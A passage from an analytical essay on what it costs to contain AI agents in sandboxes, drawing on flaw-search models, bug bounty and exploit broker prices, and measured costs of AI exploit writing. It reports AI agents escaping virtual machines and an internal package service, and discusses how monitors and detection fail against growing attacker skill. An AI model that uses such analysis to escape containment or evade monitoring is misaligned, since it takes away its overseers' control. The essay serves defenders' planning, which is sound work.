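The decline also requires the defender to search harder as the agent improves. If the defender always searches half as hard as the agent, the peak is 5 flaws instead of 2.5, and it occurs when the agent's effort is twice as high. If the defender's effort stays fixed, there is no decline.

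The model also assumes that the last flaw is as easy to find as the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern, though they make its last stage much slower. If both sides test at random, as in Anderson's example, they more and more often find flaws they already know. The peak is still 2.5, but at effort 30, three times the effort that empties the stock of flaws in the table, the agent still has a 38% chance of holding a flaw that the defender missed.

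### How long it takes to clear the stock

Majumdar and Chavan prove a limit on the expected number of testing rounds needed to remove all N flaws. They assume that each round has at least a probability ε of finding any given flaw that remains, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. The limit is then N/ε.

With 100 flaws and a 1% chance per round, the limit is 10,000 rounds. This is very cautious, because a round that misses one flaw may find another. The same theorem gives a tighter limit of about 560 rounds on average, and after 921 rounds the chance that any flaw remains is at most 1%.

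The number of rounds a defender needs depends far more on how hard the flaws are to find than on how many there are. If each round has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, a defender who wants 99% confidence of finding them all needs only about 230 more rounds for 1,000 flaws than for 100. If that chance drops to 0.1%, the defender needs about ten times as many rounds. On Anderson's corrected figures, where a year of testing has a 1% chance of finding any given bug, clearing all million bugs with 99% confidence would take about 1,800 years.

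Repairs that fix several flaws at once can greatly reduce the number of rounds a defender needs. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, each round tests one attack picked at random. With 100 attacks and a separate repair for each, the defender needs about 519 rounds on average to clear them all. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten, and one repair stops a whole family, the defender needs about 29. A repair that stops a whole family corresponds to Anderson's new compiler. If repairs fail half the time, the upper limit on the expected time at most doubles, provided that a failed repair doesn't break an earlier one.

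The result is weaker when the attack surface keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender can still eventually deal with each attack, and with everything that existed at any given stage. But if the list of possible attacks is endless and the defence stops one more each round, some attack still works after every round, even though the defence eventually stops each one. A defender who stops adding features to a sandbox can therefore reach a point where no attack works, but may never reach it while still adding them.

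If flaws arrive at a steady rate, the defender's average backlog of open flaws equals the number that appear each month multiplied by the number of months each one survives. If two appear each month and survive for ten months, the average is 20. Cutting their survival to one month leaves 2, and cutting it to three days leaves 0.2. If they arrive independently, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 86% in the one-month case and 18% in the three-day case. After the old flaws are gone, the defender's bill therefore settles at the cost of finding and removing new ones quickly, rather than falling to zero.

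### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The best-known evidence on overlap comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which examined a private collection of zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws that have no patch). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* summarises the results. The chance that someone else would independently discover a given flaw was below 1% in the first ninety days and 5.7% within a year. Over the life of the collection, 40% of the flaws became public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

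A defender who waits for others to find the agent's flaw would therefore usually wait for years. But the collection was small and may have been unusual. Ablon, who co-wrote the study, also cautioned that it compared private data with public data, while ideally it would have compared several private collections. If two groups found the same flaw and both kept it secret, the study would have missed the overlap. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* thought the average lifetime was closer to one year.

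The age of the software may matter too. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports on work by Katie Moussouris, then at the bug-reporting company HackerOne, with researchers from MIT, Harvard and Facebook. They put the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. These figures come from a simulation of the market for flaws, so they are weaker evidence than counts of real discoveries. If the percentages are the share of a defender's finds that an attacker also holds, the defender must fix about 11 flaws in young software to remove one that the attacker holds, and about 125 in mature software.

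This looks like the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, in which overlap rises as the search goes on. The difference is probably because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Everyone finds the easy ones while the software is new, and finding the rest takes luck or an unusual skill. Anderson similarly notes in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then a second tester quickly finds several more bugs.

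This is a problem for sandboxes, because the kernels and hypervisors they rely on are mostly mature software. Moussouris proposed investing in better tools for finding flaws, because her team's model suggested that these would deplete attackers' collections of flaws much faster than rewards for individual flaws would.

### Two copies of one model

Human experts differ in training, tools and interests, which helps explain why they find different flaws. Two copies of one model have the same training and are likely to try many of the same things, so the flaws they find should overlap much more than those found by two people. The human figures can't be used to estimate how much more. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that highly optimised search tools might find more of the same flaws, and showed that this would favour defence.

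For example, if ten flaws each have a 50% chance of turning up in a search, and the agent and the defender each search once, then on average 2.5 flaws are known only to the agent, as at the peak in the table. If five of the flaws are instead easy for this model, with a 90% chance each, and the other five are hard, with a 10% chance each, both sides still find five flaws on average, but the expected number known only to the agent drops to 0.9. Flaws that both copies miss do no harm, at least until a better model arrives.

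The hard flaws become the main problem when the defender tries to find every remaining flaw. After ten searches by the defender and one by the agent, the expected number of flaws known only to the agent is about 0.17 in the mixed case, compared with 0.005 when every flaw has a 50% chance of being found in each search. Almost all of that 0.17 comes from the hard flaws.

The number of searches matters as much as the overlap. If the model finds a particular flaw only once in 1,000 searches, a hundred practice searches have about a 10% chance of revealing it, while 10,000 searches by deployed copies of the agent will almost certainly find it. A company that runs millions of agent sessions could reach that number even if very few of the agents looked for a way out. The defender can compensate by giving its testers the source code and more time, but a few tests that find nothing don't mean that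 no flaws remain. In the Trail of Bits exercise, the model got out of the updated virtual machine twice more.

### Removing an ability or keeping watch

A defender can also limit what a successful attacker can do. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare ways of doing this against an attacker whose capability keeps growing. The two US Federal Reserve system economists call their model one of "co-evolution" because attack and defence develop together.

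Detection has to keep pace with the attacker's current capability, so the defender must keep spending more on it. Deletion removes a dangerous ability outright, for example by revoking a password or taking away a destructive tool, so it works against an attacker of any skill.

The total cost of detection over all future periods is today's cost per period divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate of the attacker's capability. The discount rate measures how much less a future cost matters than a present one. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, detection initially costs 0.5 per period, the discount rate is 10%, and deletion has a one-time cost of 2. The total cost of detection is 5 if the attacker never improves, 8 if its capability grows by 3.75% per period, and 50 if it grows by 9%. As growth approaches 10%, the total rises without limit.

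AI systems' hacking skill is growing much faster than any normal discount rate, so the formula, taken literally, makes permanent detection infinitely expensive. That result probably reflects the assumption of endless steady growth more than the real cost of monitoring. The model also assumes that a unit of detection always costs the same, although better AI may make monitoring cheaper. If the price fell as fast as the attacker improved, the total cost would stay at 5.

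Even so, watching for attacks differs from removing flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that missile defence, unlike the search for flaws, probably never reaches a point where more investment on both sides favours the defender. Each interceptor can miss, so if both sides fire ten times as many missiles, ten times as many get through. Monitoring an agent is similar if the monitor misses a fixed share of escape attempts. A monitor that misses 10% lets through one attempt in ten, and ten in a hundred, however much computing power the defender adds to handle the extra volume.

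Partial hardening, which makes a dangerous action harder without ruling it out, falls between deletion and detection. The defender needs only a fixed amount of extra hardening for each tenfold gain in the attacker's capability, unless that growing capability opens new routes. In that case, the defender must keep replacing hardening that no longer works. In one illustrative example, where hardening costs 0.5 per unit and the attacker's capability grows by 9%, the total cost is 0.45 without new routes and about 25 with them, compared with 50 for detection. As with the stock of flaws, most of the difference comes from whether the attack surface keeps growing.

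Deletion costs an AI company more than the model's one-off price, because the agent also loses usefulness every year. Removing network access might cost little to implement, but if it makes an agent worth $10 million a year 20% less useful, the company loses $2 million a year, and more as the agent becomes more valuable. Deletion also has to remove the resource rather than just block access to it. An agent can't get a password that was never on the machine, but it may regain a network connection that is only blocked by software if it breaks that software.

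Nagaraj and Lee stress that detection and deletion can't simply replace each other, because they protect against different kinds of harm. In their model, detection limits damage the defender can undo, while only prevention reduces irreversible damage. They also find that prevention discourages attackers from building up their skills. That effect probably doesn't apply to containment, because companies make agents better at programming for commercial reasons and would do so even if every sandbox were perfect.

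### The forecast of an eventual advantage for defence

Some security researchers expect AI searches for software flaws to favour defenders in the long run, after a rough 2026 and 2027. They reason that there were never enough human experts to examine more than a small part of the world's software, so attackers and defenders seldom found the same flaws. AI can read code that nobody has checked for security, and developers can use it on new code before they release it. Garfinkel and Dafoe say this works only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

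The rough period comes from the old flaws. Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch is in more danger than before. AI also helps attackers turn that knowledge into a working attack faster.

A major uncertainty is whether the first very capable model finds most of the serious flaws or only the easiest ones. If serious flaws are usually obvious to anyone who reads the right piece of code, later models will find fewer and fewer. Anderson gives a less encouraging rule for large systems. After t hours of testing and repair, further testing finds failures at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Each tenfold increase in total testing therefore reveals about the same number of new flaws. If testers are finding one flaw per 1,000 hours after 100,000 hours, they will find about 230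 more by a million hours. The rule holds only over a certain range, but within that range testers keep finding new flaws.

The same rule suggests that each big improvement in AI will bring back some of the danger. A model that searches ten times as efficiently finds the remaining flaws ten times as fast, because all the earlier testing used weaker tools. To bring the rate back to its old level, the defender must run the new model for 90% as many hours as the earlier testing took. If that testing took 100,000 hours, 1,000 copies of the new model could do this in under four days. Fixing the flaws they find may take much longer, especially if the defender already has a backlog.

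The more lasting objection is that programmers keep adding new code, which brings new flaws. According to Anderson, experienced testers know that most bugs are in recently added code. If AI helps programmers write ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, defenders must remove flaws ten times as fast to keep the number of unfixed flaws constant. Checking code before release could keep out many of these flaws, but only if it also catches the ones that the next model will be able to find. The strongest protection is a core so small and stable that engineers can test it exhaustively or prove mathematically that it is correct.

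The slow spread of repairs is less of a problem for a sandbox than for software in general. An AI company controls its own machines, so it can apply an update without waiting for millions of customers to install it, although it may still depend on a supplier to write it. Slow repairs elsewhere make an escape more damaging, because an agent that gets out will find more vulnerable systems to attack.

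Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns against expecting a single answer. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. Defenders' advantages include being able to shape their own systems and observe what happens inside them. Sandbox operators can do both unusually well, so they should benefit from using AI to search for flaws sooner than most defenders.

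The bill is therefore most likely to peak and then fall for a small sandbox that rarely changes. A general-purpose agent needs new tools and connections, so its defender should expect a continuing bill, with a jump in spending whenever a much better model arrives. The timing is awkward because the company must first run the new model in a sandbox tested only with weaker models. The July 2026 escape also happened during testing, before any repairs that such tests are meant to prompt.

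## What bug bounties and exploit brokers say an escape costs

Most of the results so far depend on how much an attacker must spend to find a way out, and that figure is an assumption in the models. Market prices for ways to break virtual machines and other kinds of isolation offer a rough estimate. Software makers pay bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Exploit brokers buy working exploits and resell them, usually to governments.

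### The cost to break a system

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's strength by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already judged ciphers this way. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can reuse the method on ten or more victims. Reuse matters for containment because a company may run thousands of identical sandboxes, and one exploit could work on all of them.

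Schechter later called a version of this measure the "market price of vulnerability", according to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). The measure fits the model of a race to find a flaw, in which the agent's cost to break the sandbox is c/r, its search cost divided by its skill. The defence needed to deter the agent is inversely proportional to that cost, so if an escape costs the agent $25,000 instead of $250,000, the defender needs ten times as much defence.

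*Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) treats a system's risk as depending on how many potential adversaries it has as well as on its strength. A sandbox that costs $250,000 to break may hold one agent but fail against a million sessions that each spend a dollar looking for a way out.

### What a claimed or unclaimed reward proves

A claimed reward sets an upper limit on the cost to break. Schechter reasons that if a tester will hand over an exploit for a certain sum, a criminal could have bought it for the same sum. The limit is only rough because it excludes what unsuccessful teams spent. If ten teams each spend $40,000 and one wins a $250,000 reward, the winner profits, but the teams together spent $400,000, which is more than the reward.

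A lower bound on the cost to break is harder to establish. Schechter proposes that the software maker offer a fixed reward for every new flaw and repair each one until the reports stop. By then, anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have reported it, so the cost to break must be at least as high as the reward. This works only if capable people know about the offer, believe they will be paid and have no better use for their time. Even then, a team that sees a one-in-five chance of winning $250,000 should spend no more than $50,000 on the attempt. An unclaimed prize of that size may therefore be evidence only that nobody expected to succeed for $50,000.

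A high fixed reward can also make the buyer overpay for easy flaws. Schechter proposes starting with a low reward and raising it over time. If the best tester needs $8,000 to find a flaw and the second best needs $12,000, the best tester can't safely wait for the reward to pass $12,000, because the second best would claim it first. The buyer pays between $8,000 and $12,000 and learns roughly what the flaw cost to find.

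### What breaking isolation pays

The prices below come from open programmes and one contest. kvmCTF is Google's reward programme for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Google (2024) set a top reward of $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing anywhere in the host's memory, and $10,000 for the most limited kind of unauthorised reading. At the Pwn2Own contest, teams attack current products for prizes.

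| Target | What the attacker must achieve | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM, through kvmCTF | Full escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 | Paid in July 2026 |
| Microsoft Hyper-V, at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 | Unclaimed |
| VMware ESX, at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Working exploit of the hypervisor | $200,000 | Paid in May 2026 |
| Google Chrome | Exploit chain through all the browser's defences | Up to $250,000 | Paid in October 2026 |
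| Google Cloud | Full administrative control | $250,000 | Introduced in November 2026 |
| Google Pixel phone | Lasting control of its security chip without any action by the user | Up to $1.5 million | Raised from $1 million in 2026 |

*Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) describes the cloud offer, and SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives the phone and Chrome maximums. The same $250,000 is offered for four very different targets, which suggests that sponsors choose a round number more than they discover a market price. These figures are best read as offers that someone may or may not have accepted.

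The KVM reward shows that an unclaimed offer proves little. *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 16 years, and Google was offering $250,000 for such an escape for about the last two. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* reports that the finder says he based his kvmCTF entry on the flaw. During those two years, the unclaimed reward showed only that no willing researcher could find the flaw cheaply enough, which depended on the researchers as well as on KVM.

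The programme also pays for flaws in only part of a real sandbox. Techzine notes that it excludes flaws in QEMU, a program that often supplies a virtual machine's simulated devices. An agent can escape through whichever part is weakest, so even if an exploit for the hypervisor's core is expensive, one for another part may be much cheaper.

The unclaimed Hyper-V prize is the best candidate for a lower bound on the cost of an escape. AnIntent, a technology website, reports that it was the largest single prize at the contest and that no team produced a successful escape. The competition was strong. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that teams won $1,298,250 for 47 zero-day flaws, an average of about $27,600 each. But a contest has a fixed date, and a team may prefer to spend its time on several easier targets. I take the result as weak evidence that a Hyper-V escape would have cost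 human teams more than winning most of the other prizes in May 2026, and as no evidence about what one would cost an AI system.

Chrome's older price list gives a rough idea of how much isolation adds to the reward. SC Magazine's *Google beefs up Chrome bug bounty program* reports that in 2024 Google offered up to $55,000 for running an attacker's code inside one of the browser's sandboxed processes and up to $250,000 for running it outside the sandbox. The difference, up to $195,000, is what Google would pay for a way out of the sandbox if the attacker could already run code inside it. A contained agent can already run code inside its sandbox, so the difference is a closer comparison than the full reward.

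### Why brokers pay more

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that brokers typically offer orders of magnitude more than software makers' bounties, though for a much narrower set of flaws. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, about twelve times what Google offered.

A software maker buys information about an exploit so that it can fix the flaw, and the exploit stops working once users install the fix. A broker's customer wants to keep using the exploit, so it pays for secrecy. If an exploit lasts 6.9 years, the average in RAND's collection, a $3 million price comes to about $435,000 per year of use.

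Exclusivity raises the price further, because every additional owner might use the exploit carelessly and expose it. By contrast, Russian hackers sold a non-exclusive exploit for a flaw in how Windows handled a type of image file at $4,000 a copy, according to Financial Cryptography. That price is a poor guide to the cost of finding the flaw, because the sellers could collect it many times.

Reliability also costs money. A bounty hunter usually only has to show that an attack works, while an intelligence agency needs it to work on many devices without crashing them. Some of the broker's price therefore pays for the development and maintenance that Dowd described. Another part may compensate sellers for legal risk, lost recognition, or discomfort at not knowing how a customer will use the exploit.

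An agent trying to leave a sandbox needs almost none of this, so broker prices are a poor estimate of its costs. Bounties are a closer estimate. Criminal markets might offer a third comparison, but they are hard to observe. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), Allodi infiltrated a prominent Russian market because the economic factors behind attackers' decisions were still unclear and unquantified.

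### What happened when Google tripled its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade with little change. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used the increase as a natural experiment. For January 2023 to December 2024, they counted 957 distinct, confirmed flaws from 487 researchers in the programme that raised its rewards, and 367 from 199 researchers in two programmes that did not.

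The elasticity in the last column is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward. A value of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws.

| Type of flaw | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
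| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

Higher rewards had a weak effect on the total number of reports, but the number of exceptionally good reports tripled. The effect was strongest for flaws in Google's most sensitive services, where the elasticity was 7.24. Reports of these flaws rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. The earlier rate is based on only about six flaws, so the elasticity estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4.

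Established researchers found more of the most valuable flaws than before, apparently because the search had become worth their time. The number of newcomers per month barely changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think the programme attracts both professionals, who are motivated by money, and people who find flaws by accident and report them almost regardless of the reward.

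The result is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for the most sensitive services, but no clear jump in the total. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the total no longer rose. They know of no big change in rival programmes during those months, but could not check every broker.

The study also gives a rough estimate of the discovery cost κ, for which the contest models used an invented value. Multiplying the numbers in the table shows that Google's monthly spending rose by about $148,000 and brought in 13 more flaws, or about $11,500 for each extra one. For high and critical flaws, the figure is about $17,100. Both figures are more than twice the average reward because Google also paid the higher rewards for flaws it would have received anyway. The estimate excludes the cost of checking and repairing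 the flaws, and it assumes that the higher rewards caused the whole increase.

The number of serious flaws reported after rewards rose is worrying for containment. Skilled people could probably have found them earlier but were busy with something else. A programme with low rewards and few reports can therefore leave many findable flaws undiscovered, and an agent that can search with almost no effort doesn't need a higher reward to start looking. The later data is more hopeful. The most valuable reports tapered off towards the end of 2025, which may mean that fewer such flaws were left to find.

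### How large a bounty should be

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, work out the best bounty for a software maker whose product may contain a severe flaw. Ethical hackers and criminals race to find it, and only the first one gains anything. A larger bounty makes the ethical hackers search harder, so they win more often. The software maker should pay more when a breach would do more damage or when criminals would gain more from one. It can pay less when ethical hackers also value the recognition. The best bounty is

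½ (D + We/f − R) − (n + q)(n + q − 1)e / (2qK).

Here D is the damage from a breach, W is what the criminals would gain, and R is the value of recognition. There are n ethical hackers and q criminals, and effort costs them e and f respectively. K is the probability that the released product contains a severe flaw. The first part of the formula reflects what is at stake. The second part lowers the bounty when extra money would do little to change who wins the race, for instance because there are many competitors or there is probably no severe flaw to find.

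In one example, a breach would cost the software maker $300,000 and earn the criminals $100,000, and recognition is worth $20,000. Two ethical hackers and two criminals are searching, effort costs each side $20,000, and there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists. The best bounty is $70,000. If the flaw exists, offering that sum reduces the chance that a criminal finds it first from 67% to 52%. The expected saving, after paying the bounty, is only about $5,000. Gal-Or and colleagues also count the benefit of hackers in a programme agreeing to report what they find privately instead of publishing it.

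AI can raise or lower the best bounty. If it makes effort 20% cheaper for criminals alone, the best bounty in this example rises to $82,500. If it makes effort 20% cheaper for everyone, the best bounty rises to $94,000, because each dollar buys more searching by the ethical hackers. If the software maker uses AI to clean up its code and the chance of a remaining flaw falls from 50% to 40%, the best bounty drops to $40,000.

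The theory only partly fits containment. A bounty can't buy off an agent inside a sandbox. It can only pay outsiders to find the flaw first, which raises the defender's own rate of discovery. If the attacker's advantage is large enough relative to its costs, no bounty is worth offering. An agent that searches at the defender's expense has a very low f, so its advantage could well be that large. The defender would then do better to spend the money on its own search.

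### How AI-written reports changed the programmes

Google sharply increased its spending on rewards before it changed its prices. Google (2025) reports awarding just under $12 million to more than 600 researchers in 2024. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports a record total of over $17 million for the next year, awarded to more than 700 researchers. The average per researcher rose from roughly $20,000 to $24,000. One invitation-only event on cloud products accounted for $1.6 million and 130 reports, or about $12,300 per report.

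We can't tell from these totals how much of the growth came from AI. The higher rewards introduced in July 2024 applied to all of 2025, and Google added AI products to its programmes during the year. Wang and colleagues report that AI tools for writing bug reports spread widely in 2025 and led to a large number of worthless submissions, so they ended their main analysis with 2024.

In spring 2026 Google cut most of its Chrome rewards. The base payment for a memory flaw became $500, with more for flaws that were easier to reach or exploit, and researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of what they were. Google said that AI had made long reports effortless to write and that its own tools could now explain flaws and suggest repairs, so it wanted short reports with proof that the flaw was real. For Android, it moved money towards flaws that AI tools have more trouble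 finding.

Google partially reversed the cuts after about five months (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). On 13 October it quadrupled the base payment to $2,000 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Demonstrating a controlled write in one of the browser's more important processes could now earn up to $20,000. In 2024 the lowest standard payment for memory corruption had been $7,000, according to SecurityWeek.

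| Date | Lowest standard payment for a Chrome memory flaw | Highest reward for a full exploit chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7,000 | $250,000 |
| May 2026 | $500 | $250,000 |
| October 2026 | $2,000 | $250,000 |

Other programmes stopped taking reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in widely used open-source software, paused in spring 2026 after an influx of AI-assisted research. In October, Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its products through its open-source programme. Keverenge attributes this to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (*Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). Google's pause runs to the end of the year, and the company expects to give an update in early 2027 (BriefTea, *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*).

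A flood of bad reports makes bounties a weaker measure of security, as well as creating work for maintainers. Schechter's floor depends on reports stopping because nobody can find more flaws at that price. When a programme closes or runs months behind, a lack of reports is no evidence of that. The full price of a flaw also includes checking every report, including the wrong ones. If one report in twenty is real and each takes $200 of an engineer's time to check, a flaw with a $500 reward costs $4,500.

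### Have exploits become cheaper?

Google's payments for individual Chrome flaws fell sharply between 2025 and August 2026. In 2025 it paid $43,000 for one critical memory flaw, SecurityWeek reported, and $50,000 each for two flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, according to OODA Loop's *Google Pays $100,000 in Rewards for Two Chrome Vulnerabilities*. In early 2026 it paid $7,000 for a high-severity flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 146 Update Patches High-Severity Vulnerabilities*. By August, release notes from Google (2026) listed payments of $1,000 and $500 for two other high-severity flaws. These flaws differ in kind and seriousness, so the payments don't form a proper price series, but the drop is much too large for those differences to explain all of it.

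The supply of flaws also grew sharply over the same period. The Chrome release with the two $50,000 rewards fixed 20 flaws, for which Google paid $130,000 in total. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one release a year later fixed 353. At the earlier average of $6,500 per flaw, that release would have cost Google about $2.3 million.

Google also relies less on outsiders to find flaws than it did. *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Google uses its Gemini models to find, sort and repair Chrome's flaws, and the August release notes credit many of the critical ones to Google itself. This matches the bounty formula, in which a software maker that cleans up its own code should offer less. The fall in payments probably reflects cheaper discovery on both sides of the market, but it also reflects Google's greater ability to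 find flaws itself, so it isn't a direct measure of how far attackers' costs have fallen.

Prices for complete attacks did not fall. Chrome's top reward stayed at $250,000, the top Android reward rose by half, and Google added the new cloud reward. One explanation is that the skill to join several flaws into a reliable chain is still scarce. Another is that Google hasn't updated an old number. How often people claim a fixed reward is a better measure of difficulty than the reward's size, because more frequent claims at the same price suggest that the work has become easier.

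The clearest case so far came in October 2026, when Google paid its $250,000 maximum to XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking tools, for a full Chrome exploit chain. Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reports that XBOW's researchers built it with an OpenAI model in six days. Dowd's junior employee needed eight months for a first exploit of a much older version of Chrome and about a week and a half for each later one. The AI-assisted team was therefore far faster than a beginner and somewhat faster than someone who already knew the target well, even though Chrome had become harder to break.

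If a team can do in six days what Google pays $250,000 for, either Google will lower the reward or claims will multiply until it runs out of such chains to buy. One payment is not enough to tell which will happen. I found no comparable evidence for virtual machines. The KVM payment shows that a person could still win the top reward, but not how long the work took.

### Why the price may overstate an agent's cost

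Bounties and broker prices mostly reflect the cost of skilled human time. Suppose a specialist costs $25,000 a month and needs ten months to find and develop an escape. No such specialist would do it for much less than $250,000, so a $100,000 prize would go unclaimed for years. Once a model can do most of the work, the old price is a very poor guide to the cost of an escape, which is then mainly the computing power that the defender pays for.

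The price also reflects risks and rewards that matter to people but not to an agent. Researchers who sell to a broker may risk prosecution or a damaged reputation and want compensation for that, while those who report to the software maker may accept less money in return for safety and public credit. An agent faces no prosecution and has no career, so neither adjustment applies to it.

Exploit prices reflect demand as well as difficulty, which distorts comparisons between targets. Governments want to read phones, so phone exploits cost more than their difficulty alone would explain. Few buyers need to escape from a particular company's test environment, so an exploit for it might sell for almost nothing even if it was hard to build. A low price can therefore mean that a sandbox is weak or that few people want to attack it.

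In the race model, an error in the price of an escape causes a proportional error in the planned defence. If a defender assumes that an escape costs $250,000 but the agent can manage it for $2,500, the defender needs a hundred times as much defence as planned to deter it. The assumed price could also be too low, because a bounty hunter can study a copy of the target at home for months, with debugging tools and colleagues to ask, while an agent may have only a few hours and a restricted machine.

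Finally, bounties cover products that many people use, but a sandbox also contains parts that its owner built or configured. Nobody outside the company can test those parts, so exploits for them have no market price. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 through one such part, an internal package service.

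## What it costs an AI system to find and exploit a flaw

Direct measurements are a better guide to an agent's cost of escape than exploit prices are. Researchers run a model against a target many times and divide the total cost by the number of successes. When the total includes failed runs, the result corresponds to c/r in the race model, the expected cost of finding one flaw. Leaving out the failed runs can make the estimate hundreds of times too low.

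### What Anthropic spent on Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. If that means about 40, each flaw cost roughly $500, including the failed runs. The most serious flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so someone who wanted only a flaw that serious would have had to budget for the whole $20,000.

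On FFmpeg, a heavily tested library for processing video, several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

An escape also needs a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One published example cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000, and each took less than a day. Those prices exclude failed attempts, and Anthropic chose the two examples to show what the model could do. If a failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, including the failures would at most double the cost per working exploit.

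Layered defences still stopped the model in some cases. It scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times but could not exploit any of the flaws it found that could be triggered over a network. When it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it combined two to four flaws into a working exploit in nearly a dozen cases. This result is more relevant to containers, because a contained agent also starts with some access. The model also found a flaw in a production hypervisor that let a virtual machine corrupt its host's memory, but it couldn't build a working exploit.

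Carlini and colleagues expect protections that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because models get through tedious steps quickly. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to join partial exploits into a complete attack. An agent needs this ability to get through several layers of isolation.

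### How much of the jump was skill

Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checks for a similar jump across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. On a combined index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

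The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, so the rise may reflect more effort as well as more skill.

Earlier models may already have had much of Mythos Preview's skill. In curl, a small, heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company Aisle says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic published. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* describes this as reproducing Anthropic's results with smaller, cheaper models. But recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a whole codebase, so Aisle's result is weak evidence about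 the cost of a full search.

Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That mostly helps defenders, who have to check every report, whereas an agent in a sandbox can test an exploit by trying it.

### The $152 task in DARPA's competition

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

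The $152 figure is the average cost of a successful task, which according to Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, could be a repair, a correct assessment of a bug report, an input that triggered a flaw, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, enough for about 2,400 successes at that rate, but they found only 72 distinct flaws, so each flaw cost about $5,000. A single good system should spend less per flaw, because the seven teams often paid to find the same ones. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports spending $181 per competition point, compared with an average of about $293 across all the teams.

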